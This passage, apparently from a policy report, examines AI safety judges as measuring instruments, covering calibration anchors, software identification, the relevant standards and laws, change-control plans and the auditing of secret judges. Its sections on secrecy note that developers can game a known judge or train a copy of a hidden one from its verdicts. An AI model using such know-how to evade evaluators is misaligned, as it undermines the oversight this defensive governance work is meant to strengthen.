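Method B is accurate on patients but reads 10% too high on the control sample. A laboratory that trusts the control will divide all of Method B's readings by 1.1. The control then reads correctly, but every patient's result is about 9% too low, which could hide kidney disease.

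Anchors can mislead a certifying body in the same way, especially if staff wrote them to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Zhang and Yang's anchors made Gemma 4 look much stricter than it was on ordinary proposals. Suppose an old judge catches 80% of the unsafe anchors and its replacement catches 90%, but both catch 80% of the unsafe responses in real tests. The anchors are not commutable for these two judges, and a body that relied on them would wrongly conclude that the new judge is better at catching unsafe responses in real tests.

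To check for this, the body can have both judges score the anchors and a sample of real responses that experts have also labelled. If the judges differ by a similar amount on both sets, the anchors are suitable for that comparison. The body has to repeat the check for each new judge, because commutability depends on the methods being compared. Using unedited responses from recent tests as anchors makes a lack of commutability less likely, though these anchors will also become unrepresentative as systems change.

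### Type approval and software identification

An authority evaluates one or more examples of a fuel pump model and certifies the type. Inspectors then verify that each pump matches the certified type and works within its limits, without re-examining the design. The same approach could work for AI judges. One body would qualify an exact combination of model, prompt, settings and code, and each testing laboratory would run a set of anchors to verify its own installation.

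This works only if an inspector can tell which software an instrument is running. OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023) sets out how:

- Each piece of software that affects the legal result has a unique identification, which the instrument can display or transmit.
- Any change to this software requires a new identification.
- The certificate states the identification and explains how to display it.
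- A time-stamped log, or audit trail, records updates and changes to important settings.
- The software has no hidden or undocumented functions.

These guidelines are for people who write the rules for particular instruments, so they don't bind anyone who runs a model judge. But inspectors already use the same ideas. WELMEC's *Guide 7.2* (2026), the European guide to software in measuring instruments, takes its definition of an audit trail from OIML.

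Manufacturers may separate the software that affects the legal result from the rest. For a judge, the weights, prompt, parser and threshold belong with the software that affects the result, but the code that formats the final report could be kept separate. The certifying body could then redesign its reports without requalifying the judge.

OIML also gives the example of an instrument containing a neural network whose weights change from time to time. After each change, the instrument calculates a hash of all the weights and records it in the audit trail. The matching weights stay in the instrument, or in external storage if space is limited, for as long as national law requires, so an inspector can later recover the exact network behind a disputed result.

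A certifying body can do all this with an open-weight judge, but not with a hosted one, whose weights it doesn't have. A provider could help by publishing a hash of the weights and attaching a digital signature to each verdict. Someone would still have to inspect the provider's servers to confirm that the hash belonged to the model that produced the verdicts.

### Where the analogy is weak

A judge's verdict may be a classification rather than a measurement. "Safe" and "unsafe" are categories without a size, like blood groups. Metrologists call such characteristics nominal properties, and OIML states that "measurement does not apply to nominal properties". OIML also says that measurement can involve counting, so the share of unsafe responses, which is a count divided by a total, can be measured. The judge therefore classifies each response, and the certifying body measures the rate of unsafe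 ones. The uncertainty budget applies to that rate, while sensitivity and the false alarm rate describe the classification.

Metrologists are also giving classification more attention. A draft of the vocabulary's fourth edition, JCGM (2023), adds a chapter on nominal properties and "examination", its word for determining them. Much of the chapter comes from a vocabulary for clinical laboratories, which have long had to report categories as well as numbers.

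Harm has no unit, and neither do some properties that engineers routinely test. To find the Rockwell C hardness of a metal, a tester presses a diamond cone into it with a set force and reads the hardness from the depth of the dent. Fuel companies find a petrol's octane number by burning it in a standard engine and comparing how it burns with blends of two reference fuels. In both cases, the agreed procedure defines the result, and JCGM accepts a procedure as a reference for traceability.

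A certifying body could define "unsafe" in this way too. Its procedure would have to specify the rubric, the jurisdiction, the experts' qualifications, the number of votes and what to do when both labels seem reasonable. The result would mean "unsafe according to this procedure", which is a narrower claim than "harmful", just as a Rockwell number measures a part's hardness without establishing that the part will not break. A well-run procedure can still leave out a harm that matters, as AILuminate's does when it accepts wrong medical advice with a disclaimer.

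Reliance on human judgement is a more serious difference. A hardness test works because different laboratories get nearly the same number from the same piece of metal, and expert panels may not agree that closely. Suppose two panels follow the same procedure on the same 1,000 responses, and one finds 40 unsafe while the other finds 60. If the tolerance is 5%, the system passes with the first panel and fails with the second. JCGM calls the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete definition of what is being measured "definitional uncertainty" and treats it as the practical minimum for any measurement. A better judge can't reduce it, but the body can write a more detailed procedure, or it can include the difference between panels in its uncertainty budget and accept that it cannot decide cases near the tolerance.

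A judge's errors can depend on the item it is judging, and ordinary measurement has a similar problem. Bilirubin, a yellow pigment in blood, can affect a measurement of haemoglobin without changing the amount of haemoglobin. Metrologists call the concentration of bilirubin an influence quantity, and a laboratory can measure it and correct for its effect. The influences on a judge include language, disclaimers, attack methods and the style of the system under test. The certification body can measure the effects of the influences it knows about, but it has no complete list. A new attack could introduce an unknown influence, so calibrating the judge on old systems can't fully replace human labels of a new system's outputs.

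Sudden changes also weaken the comparison with physical instruments. BIPM's working standards wore down over years, and a mathematical model of the process helped it explain the 35 µg error. If a judge's behaviour changes overnight, a body that checks it only every six months can't date the change by interpolating between checks. However, the body can keep every response and have a requalified judge score them all again, while a shopkeeper with a faulty scale can't reweigh what customers have taken home.

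Some researchers on AI evaluation already treat judges as instruments. Zhang and Yang look for shifted zero points and lost resolution, as a laboratory would when checking a scale. Sunkavalli measures each judge's severity against human scores and tests corrections on new essays. But Zhang and Yang rely on conference reviewers and Sunkavalli on essay graders, and no chain of comparisons connects the two groups. Safety testers have a similar problem as long as each programme trains its own annotators on its own standard. Having their expert panels label some of the same responses would be an inexpensive first link.

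## What standards and laws require of a judge

Laboratories follow the practices of metrology partly because an accreditor checks that they do and can withdraw accreditation if they don't. A body that certifies AI systems with a model judge can come under the same rules, but those rules were written for physical instruments and chemical tests. The main laboratory standard, the EU AI Act and Illinois's new audit law don't mention model judges or set limits on their errors. The guidance that does mention them is voluntary.

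### Laboratory rules that already fit a judge

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Its clause on equipment, reproduced online as *6.4 Equipment*, covers software that can influence a laboratory's results. A judge that decides which responses are unsafe clearly does so, which gives the laboratory several duties:

- It must verify that the judge meets its requirements before first use and before returning it to service.
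- It must calibrate the judge if the judge's accuracy affects the validity of the reported result.
- It must record the judge's software version, calibration results and acceptance criteria.
- If the judge gives questionable results, it must stop using it and examine the effect on its work.

These duties also apply to equipment outside the laboratory's permanent control, such as a model on a provider's servers. The laboratory can't stop the provider from changing the model, but it must take practicable measures against unintended adjustments. It must also set requirements for outside suppliers and monitor them, according to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018), a clause-by-clause summary by Australia's laboratory accreditor. A contract requiring notice of every model update would help the laboratory guard against unintended adjustments and monitor the provider.

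A laboratory must validate any method it has developed itself, which currently includes nearly every judge. If it changes the method, it must determine the effect and revalidate where appropriate. The validation record must include the requirements, the method's measured performance and a statement that the method is valid for its intended use. But the laboratory chooses the requirements. It could decide that a sensitivity of 70% is enough, and an assessor who disagreed could not cite a minimum figure from the standard.

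The rules on data systems are stricter about changes. A laboratory must authorise, document and validate each change before using it, including a new configuration of off-the-shelf software. This rule would forbid a laboratory from letting its command-line client update itself between two rounds of scoring, as happened in Ferrara's study.

A laboratory that declares a pass or fail must also state its decision rule, which is how it allows for uncertainty. The customer normally has to agree to the rule in advance. In the earlier example with a tolerance of 5%, the judge flagged 8% of the responses and the corrected unsafe rate was 3.5%. A body that passes every system with an estimate below 5% would certify this one, but it would also pass a system exactly at the tolerance about half the time. A body that limits the risk of a wrong certificate to 5% would refuse, because the 8% flagged is above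 its threshold of 7.5%. Either rule could satisfy the standard, so a buyer needs to know which one was used.

### Certifiers, accreditors and their peers

ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. The person who makes the certification decision must not have taken part in the evaluation. The body may not design the products it certifies or advise their makers on them. A certifier that sold developers a safety filter based on its own judge would have a conflict of interest. The body's testing must also meet the applicable requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, so the duties above still apply to a judge when the certifier does its own testing.

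Buyers may confuse such a certificate with one for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organisation has a documented and audited process for handling AI risks, not that any particular system is safe. A developer could earn one without anybody measuring a judge's error rates.

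Accreditors assess laboratories and certifiers, and other accreditors assess the accreditors under the standard ISO/IEC 17011. *Peer Evaluators*, from IAAC, the accreditors' association for the Americas, describes how evaluators read the accreditor's documents, watch its staff assess an organisation on site and analyse how the accreditor reaches its decisions. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* explains that a single organisation of that name took over the worldwide recognition arrangements on 1 January 2026. It combines the work of ILAC, which coordinated laboratory accreditation, and ILAC's counterpart for certifiers.

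The accreditation chain therefore ends with peers who check one another, much as laboratories compare their kilograms. But peer evaluators examine competence and procedure rather than comparing measurements. Nobody in the chain has to relabel a response, so a well-run laboratory could pass every assessment with reference labels that another expert panel would reject.

Accreditation covers only the activities in an organisation's stated scope. A laboratory accredited for cybersecurity testing can't use that accreditation to vouch for a safety judge. Even if its scope included judges, assessors would have little to assess it against. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

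### Guidance that names model judges

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. Two public comments on the draft are directly relevant to certification. The Box Commons, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asked NIST to address tests whose results support certificates. NFHA, a US fair-housing organisation, in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), asked for documented procedures for replacing a judge model.

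When NFHA tested whether language models steer home buyers by race, it found that the possible retirement of its judge model was a significant operational problem. Its staff also read the raw data and found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a list of agreed practices and open questions on 13 February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The list followed the network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego. The fuller guidance, published in July, explicitly covers model judges. In it, the network asks evaluators to validate graders against human labels, use the same graders for every system they compare, and check them for bias. It also suggests using several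 judges or prediction-powered inference.

The network considers it a common and serious mistake to tune a test on the data used for the final result. Its advice concerns prompts for the system under test, but judge prompts carry the same risk. Suppose a body tries 20 judge prompts on 50 unsafe responses, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring prompt will appear to catch about 90% by luck. In practice the prompts would share many errors, so the effect would be smaller. The body can avoid this bias by using one set of responses to choose the prompt and another to measure its errors.

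The main weakness of the network's guidance for certification is that it excludes red-team tests and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). A safety certificate usually depends on one or both.

The most detailed list of what to disclose about a judge comes from a research paper, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), which has 45 questions for anyone who uses a model judge. The questions cover the model's version and access date, the prompt, how the score is calculated, the alternatives tried during tuning and any plans for retiring the judge. The cards would make a good template for a certifying body, but they set no pass mark. A user could answer "no" when asked if they had tested the judge's validity and still have a complete card.

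ISO/IEC 42119, a series of standards on testing AI, may eventually include rules for judges. MLCommons reports that parts 2 and 3 have reached the publication stage and cite its benchmarks as examples. Part 8, still a draft at the time of that report, is the natural place for such rules because it covers benchmarks and quality assessment of generative AI, including red teaming and safety evaluation. MLCommons is helping to write part 8 while running AILuminate, a benchmark whose judge the rules could cover. Standards committees need people with that experience, but they also need members who have no benchmark of their own.

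AIUC-1, a commercial standard for AI agents, relies partly on repeated third-party testing. A buyer who receives an AIUC-1 certificate should ask whether a model judge graded those tests and, if so, which version was used and what its error rates were.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, and those that serve as safety components in some regulated products. For most uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself. An independent organisation, called a notified body, takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside assessment.

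Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. These requirements apply to the system under test and set no limit on the errors of a judge used to test it. However, the provider's technical documentation must describe the testing procedures and metrics and include signed test reports. A provider that relied on a judge should describe it there.

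General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Providers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers comes closer to a rule for judges because, as the network's guidance notes, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer could hardly demonstrate any of these for a safety test without knowing which version of the judge it used and what errors that judge makes, but the code does not set an acceptable error rate.

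The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A certifying body should check which date applies to a system before it describes an assessment as a legal requirement.

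### Illinois and other US states

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement.

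The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires, in its main section, that a developer publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with that section. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but the act prescribes no test method. If a developer's framework promised to validate its judges against experts, the auditor could check whether it had done so. If the framework didn't mention judges, the developer could use a poor judge and still comply with the law.

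California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, lets organisations apply for recognition as independent verification organisations. They must show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire them. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Kalkar and colleagues list several other schemes, including a Connecticut pilot for up to five verification organisations and a federal bill that would require assessments every six months. A state that requires documented methods could reasonably treat a judge's error rates as part of the documentation.

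### Approving a new judge in advance

Rules that require validation after every change are hard to meet when providers replace their models several times a year. US medical device law addresses this by letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with an AI device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed tests. Changes outside the plan may need a new application. The FDA has already authorised devices with such plans. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, lists them among the mechanisms emphasised in healthcare.

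The FDA expects a plan to have three parts, and each has a clear equivalent for a judge.

In the description of modifications, the certification body lists the changes it expects to make, such as moving to a named successor model or rewording the prompt to reduce unreadable outputs. The plan should not include changes to the definition of harm, because they would change what the certificate means.

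In the modification protocol, the body describes how it will test each change, what result it will accept and how it will return to the old version. For example, the old and new judges score the same human-labelled responses, and the new one qualifies only if the results show that its sensitivity in each hazard category is less than five percentage points below the old one's.

In the impact assessment, the body considers what could go wrong and how the effects of several changes might add up. It also decides what happens to existing certificates if the new judge is stricter than the old one.

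A protocol like this requires a lot of human labels. Suppose that the two judges are equally sensitive but disagree on 6% of unsafe responses. For a 90% chance of showing that the loss is below five points, at the usual 5% risk of error, the body needs about 206 unsafe responses:

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.06 / 0.05² ≈ 206

Testing a judge across 12 hazard categories, as in AILuminate, would require almost 2,500 unsafe responses, plus safe ones to check for false alarms. The same responses could be reused to test later replacements, provided that they had not leaked and still resembled the responses of current systems.

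The total change across replacements needs a limit, as does each individual change. If a judge lost four percentage points of sensitivity in each of three replacements, every replacement could pass while sensitivity fell from 90% to 78%. The plan should therefore compare each new judge with both the first qualified version and its immediate predecessor.

A change plan wouldn't cover a provider's unannounced update, since nobody could test it beforehand. No equivalent of the FDA exists to approve a judge's plan, though an accreditor or the owner of a certification scheme could take on that role. The EU AI Act already has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. A change doesn't trigger a new assessment if the provider described it in the documents for the first one.

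### Disclosure against secrecy

If a certifying body publishes its whole judge, outsiders can repeat its tests, look for bias and challenge individual verdicts. Such checks are especially valuable because a judge can make errors its owner never thought to test for. A developer that loses a contract over a failed test also has a fair claim to know how the body reached its decision.

The argument for secrecy is that developers will tune their systems to score well with a known judge. They may do so without intending to cheat, by keeping whichever version scores best. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a NIST draft on AI evaluation warns of this problem, which it calls Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it can stop being a good measure. Installing the judge as a filter, as in the AILuminate example, would be an extreme case.

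Keeping a judge secret gives limited protection, because a developer that can submit responses and see each verdict can train a copy of the judge without seeing its prompt or weights. A developer that sees only a final grade can still submit many versions and advertise the best result. A body that keeps its judge secret therefore has to limit attempts, withhold most individual verdicts and publish how many times each developer tried.

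The certification body should withhold only what a developer could exploit: the judge's weights, exact prompt and anchor set. It should publish the definition of harm, the judge's version number, its error rates in each hazard category, the size of the calibration set and the decision rule. None of these would let a developer copy the judge. It should also disclose whether the judge and the system share a developer, so that outsiders can assess self-preference.

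### How to audit a secret judge

An auditor can test a judge without publishing it, and for some checks without even seeing its prompt. A reasonable audit would have four steps:

1. The auditor compares the judge's files and settings with the version record and the published hash.
2. The auditor reruns the judge on a random sample of stored responses and compares the new verdicts with the saved ones, allowing for normal variation between runs.
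3. Independent experts label new responses that the certifying body has never seen, and the judge scores them.
4. The auditor publishes the error rates alongside the judge's version number.

With 200 unsafe and 200 safe responses in the third step, a sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a false alarm rate of 5% would have a margin of about 3 points. These samples are large enough to expose a badly wrong claim about the judge but far too small to support a tolerance of 0.5%. For a hosted model, the first step can cover only the prompt, settings and code, because the auditor has no weights to check.

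Access rules can make such an audit harder. Illinois auditors may see all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. But developers may require them to work on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who can't take stored responses off site would need to run the judge and bring in experts there.

Somebody also has to hold the anchor set. A developer who held it could train on it, and a certifying body could, even unintentionally, choose anchors that suit its own judge. A neutral holder would avoid both problems. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a possible template, in which NIST tests volunteers' AI models on data the developers can't see. The first three tasks concern images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A similar programme could run each certifying body's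 judge on hidden anchors and report its errors. But if the judge were a hosted model, its provider would still receive the anchors' text.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators inside their companies, with what Kalkar and colleagues describe as "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. Anthropic then partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence, and that limited information and time raise doubts about the strength of their results.

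This kind of access could let an assessor find out what readers of a system card can't, such as which model graded a test and how many of its verdicts a person checked, but only if the assessor's scope includes the developer's graders. The developer should also let the assessor publish the judge's version and error rates, since a reader can't interpret an unsafe rate without them. Publishing the assessor's report promptly matters too, because customers may keep relying on a faulty result until it appears.

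Kalkar and colleagues also object that such arrangements depend on the developers' goodwill and let developers shape the questions. They propose that an evaluator write down the evidence it needs before testing begins, and that an independent arbitrator settle disputes about access. If a developer still withholds something, "insufficient evidence" should be a valid finding. This rule would be useful for AI judges too, because an auditor shouldn't have to either approve a result or prove it wrong when the developer won't let it rerun the judge.

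### Who pays

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. These rules remove the most obvious incentives, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their securities to another agency if the first refused a top rating.

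Model judges would make this kind of shopping easy. Suppose three certifying bodies use judges of different severity, and these measure the same system's unsafe rate as 4%, 6% and 8%. If the tolerance is 5%, the developer can pass by choosing the first body, even if all three are honest and apply their own procedures correctly.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. They also want to ban evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess. A fund would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient judge, but the result would then depend on which evaluator the administrator picked. Evaluators would still need to compare their judges on the same responses and correct for the differences. The fund could pay for those comparisons, which no single developer has much reason to finance.

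### Requirements and current practice

| Requirement | What it means for a judge | Who applies it now |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the method for its intended use | Measure sensitivity and false alarms on relevant responses | Accredited laboratories must validate their own methods; the international network recommends human validation of judges |
| Meet a minimum accuracy | Limit both error rates in each hazard category | ISO/IEC 17025, the EU AI Act and Illinois set no figure for judges |
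| Identify the version | Record the model, prompt, settings and code | Accredited laboratories must record software versions; *LLJ Cards* requests judge details voluntarily |
| Revalidate after a change | Score the same responses with the old and new judges | ISO/IEC 17025 has a general duty but no test designed for judges |
| Approve changes in advance | Agree on permitted changes, tests and limits | The FDA does this for medical devices |
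| State the decision rule | Explain how judge error affects a pass or fail | Accredited laboratories must do this for statements of conformity |
| Compare laboratories | Send the same responses to several certifying bodies | Accredited laboratories must take part in comparisons where possible; the ten-language exercise did not test judges this way |
| Disclose errors | Publish both error rates and the size of the calibration set | MLCommons published rates for its jailbreak test but not for its main safety test |
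| Allow an independent audit | Let an outsider rerun the judge and test it on new responses | Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, but not specifically of their judges |
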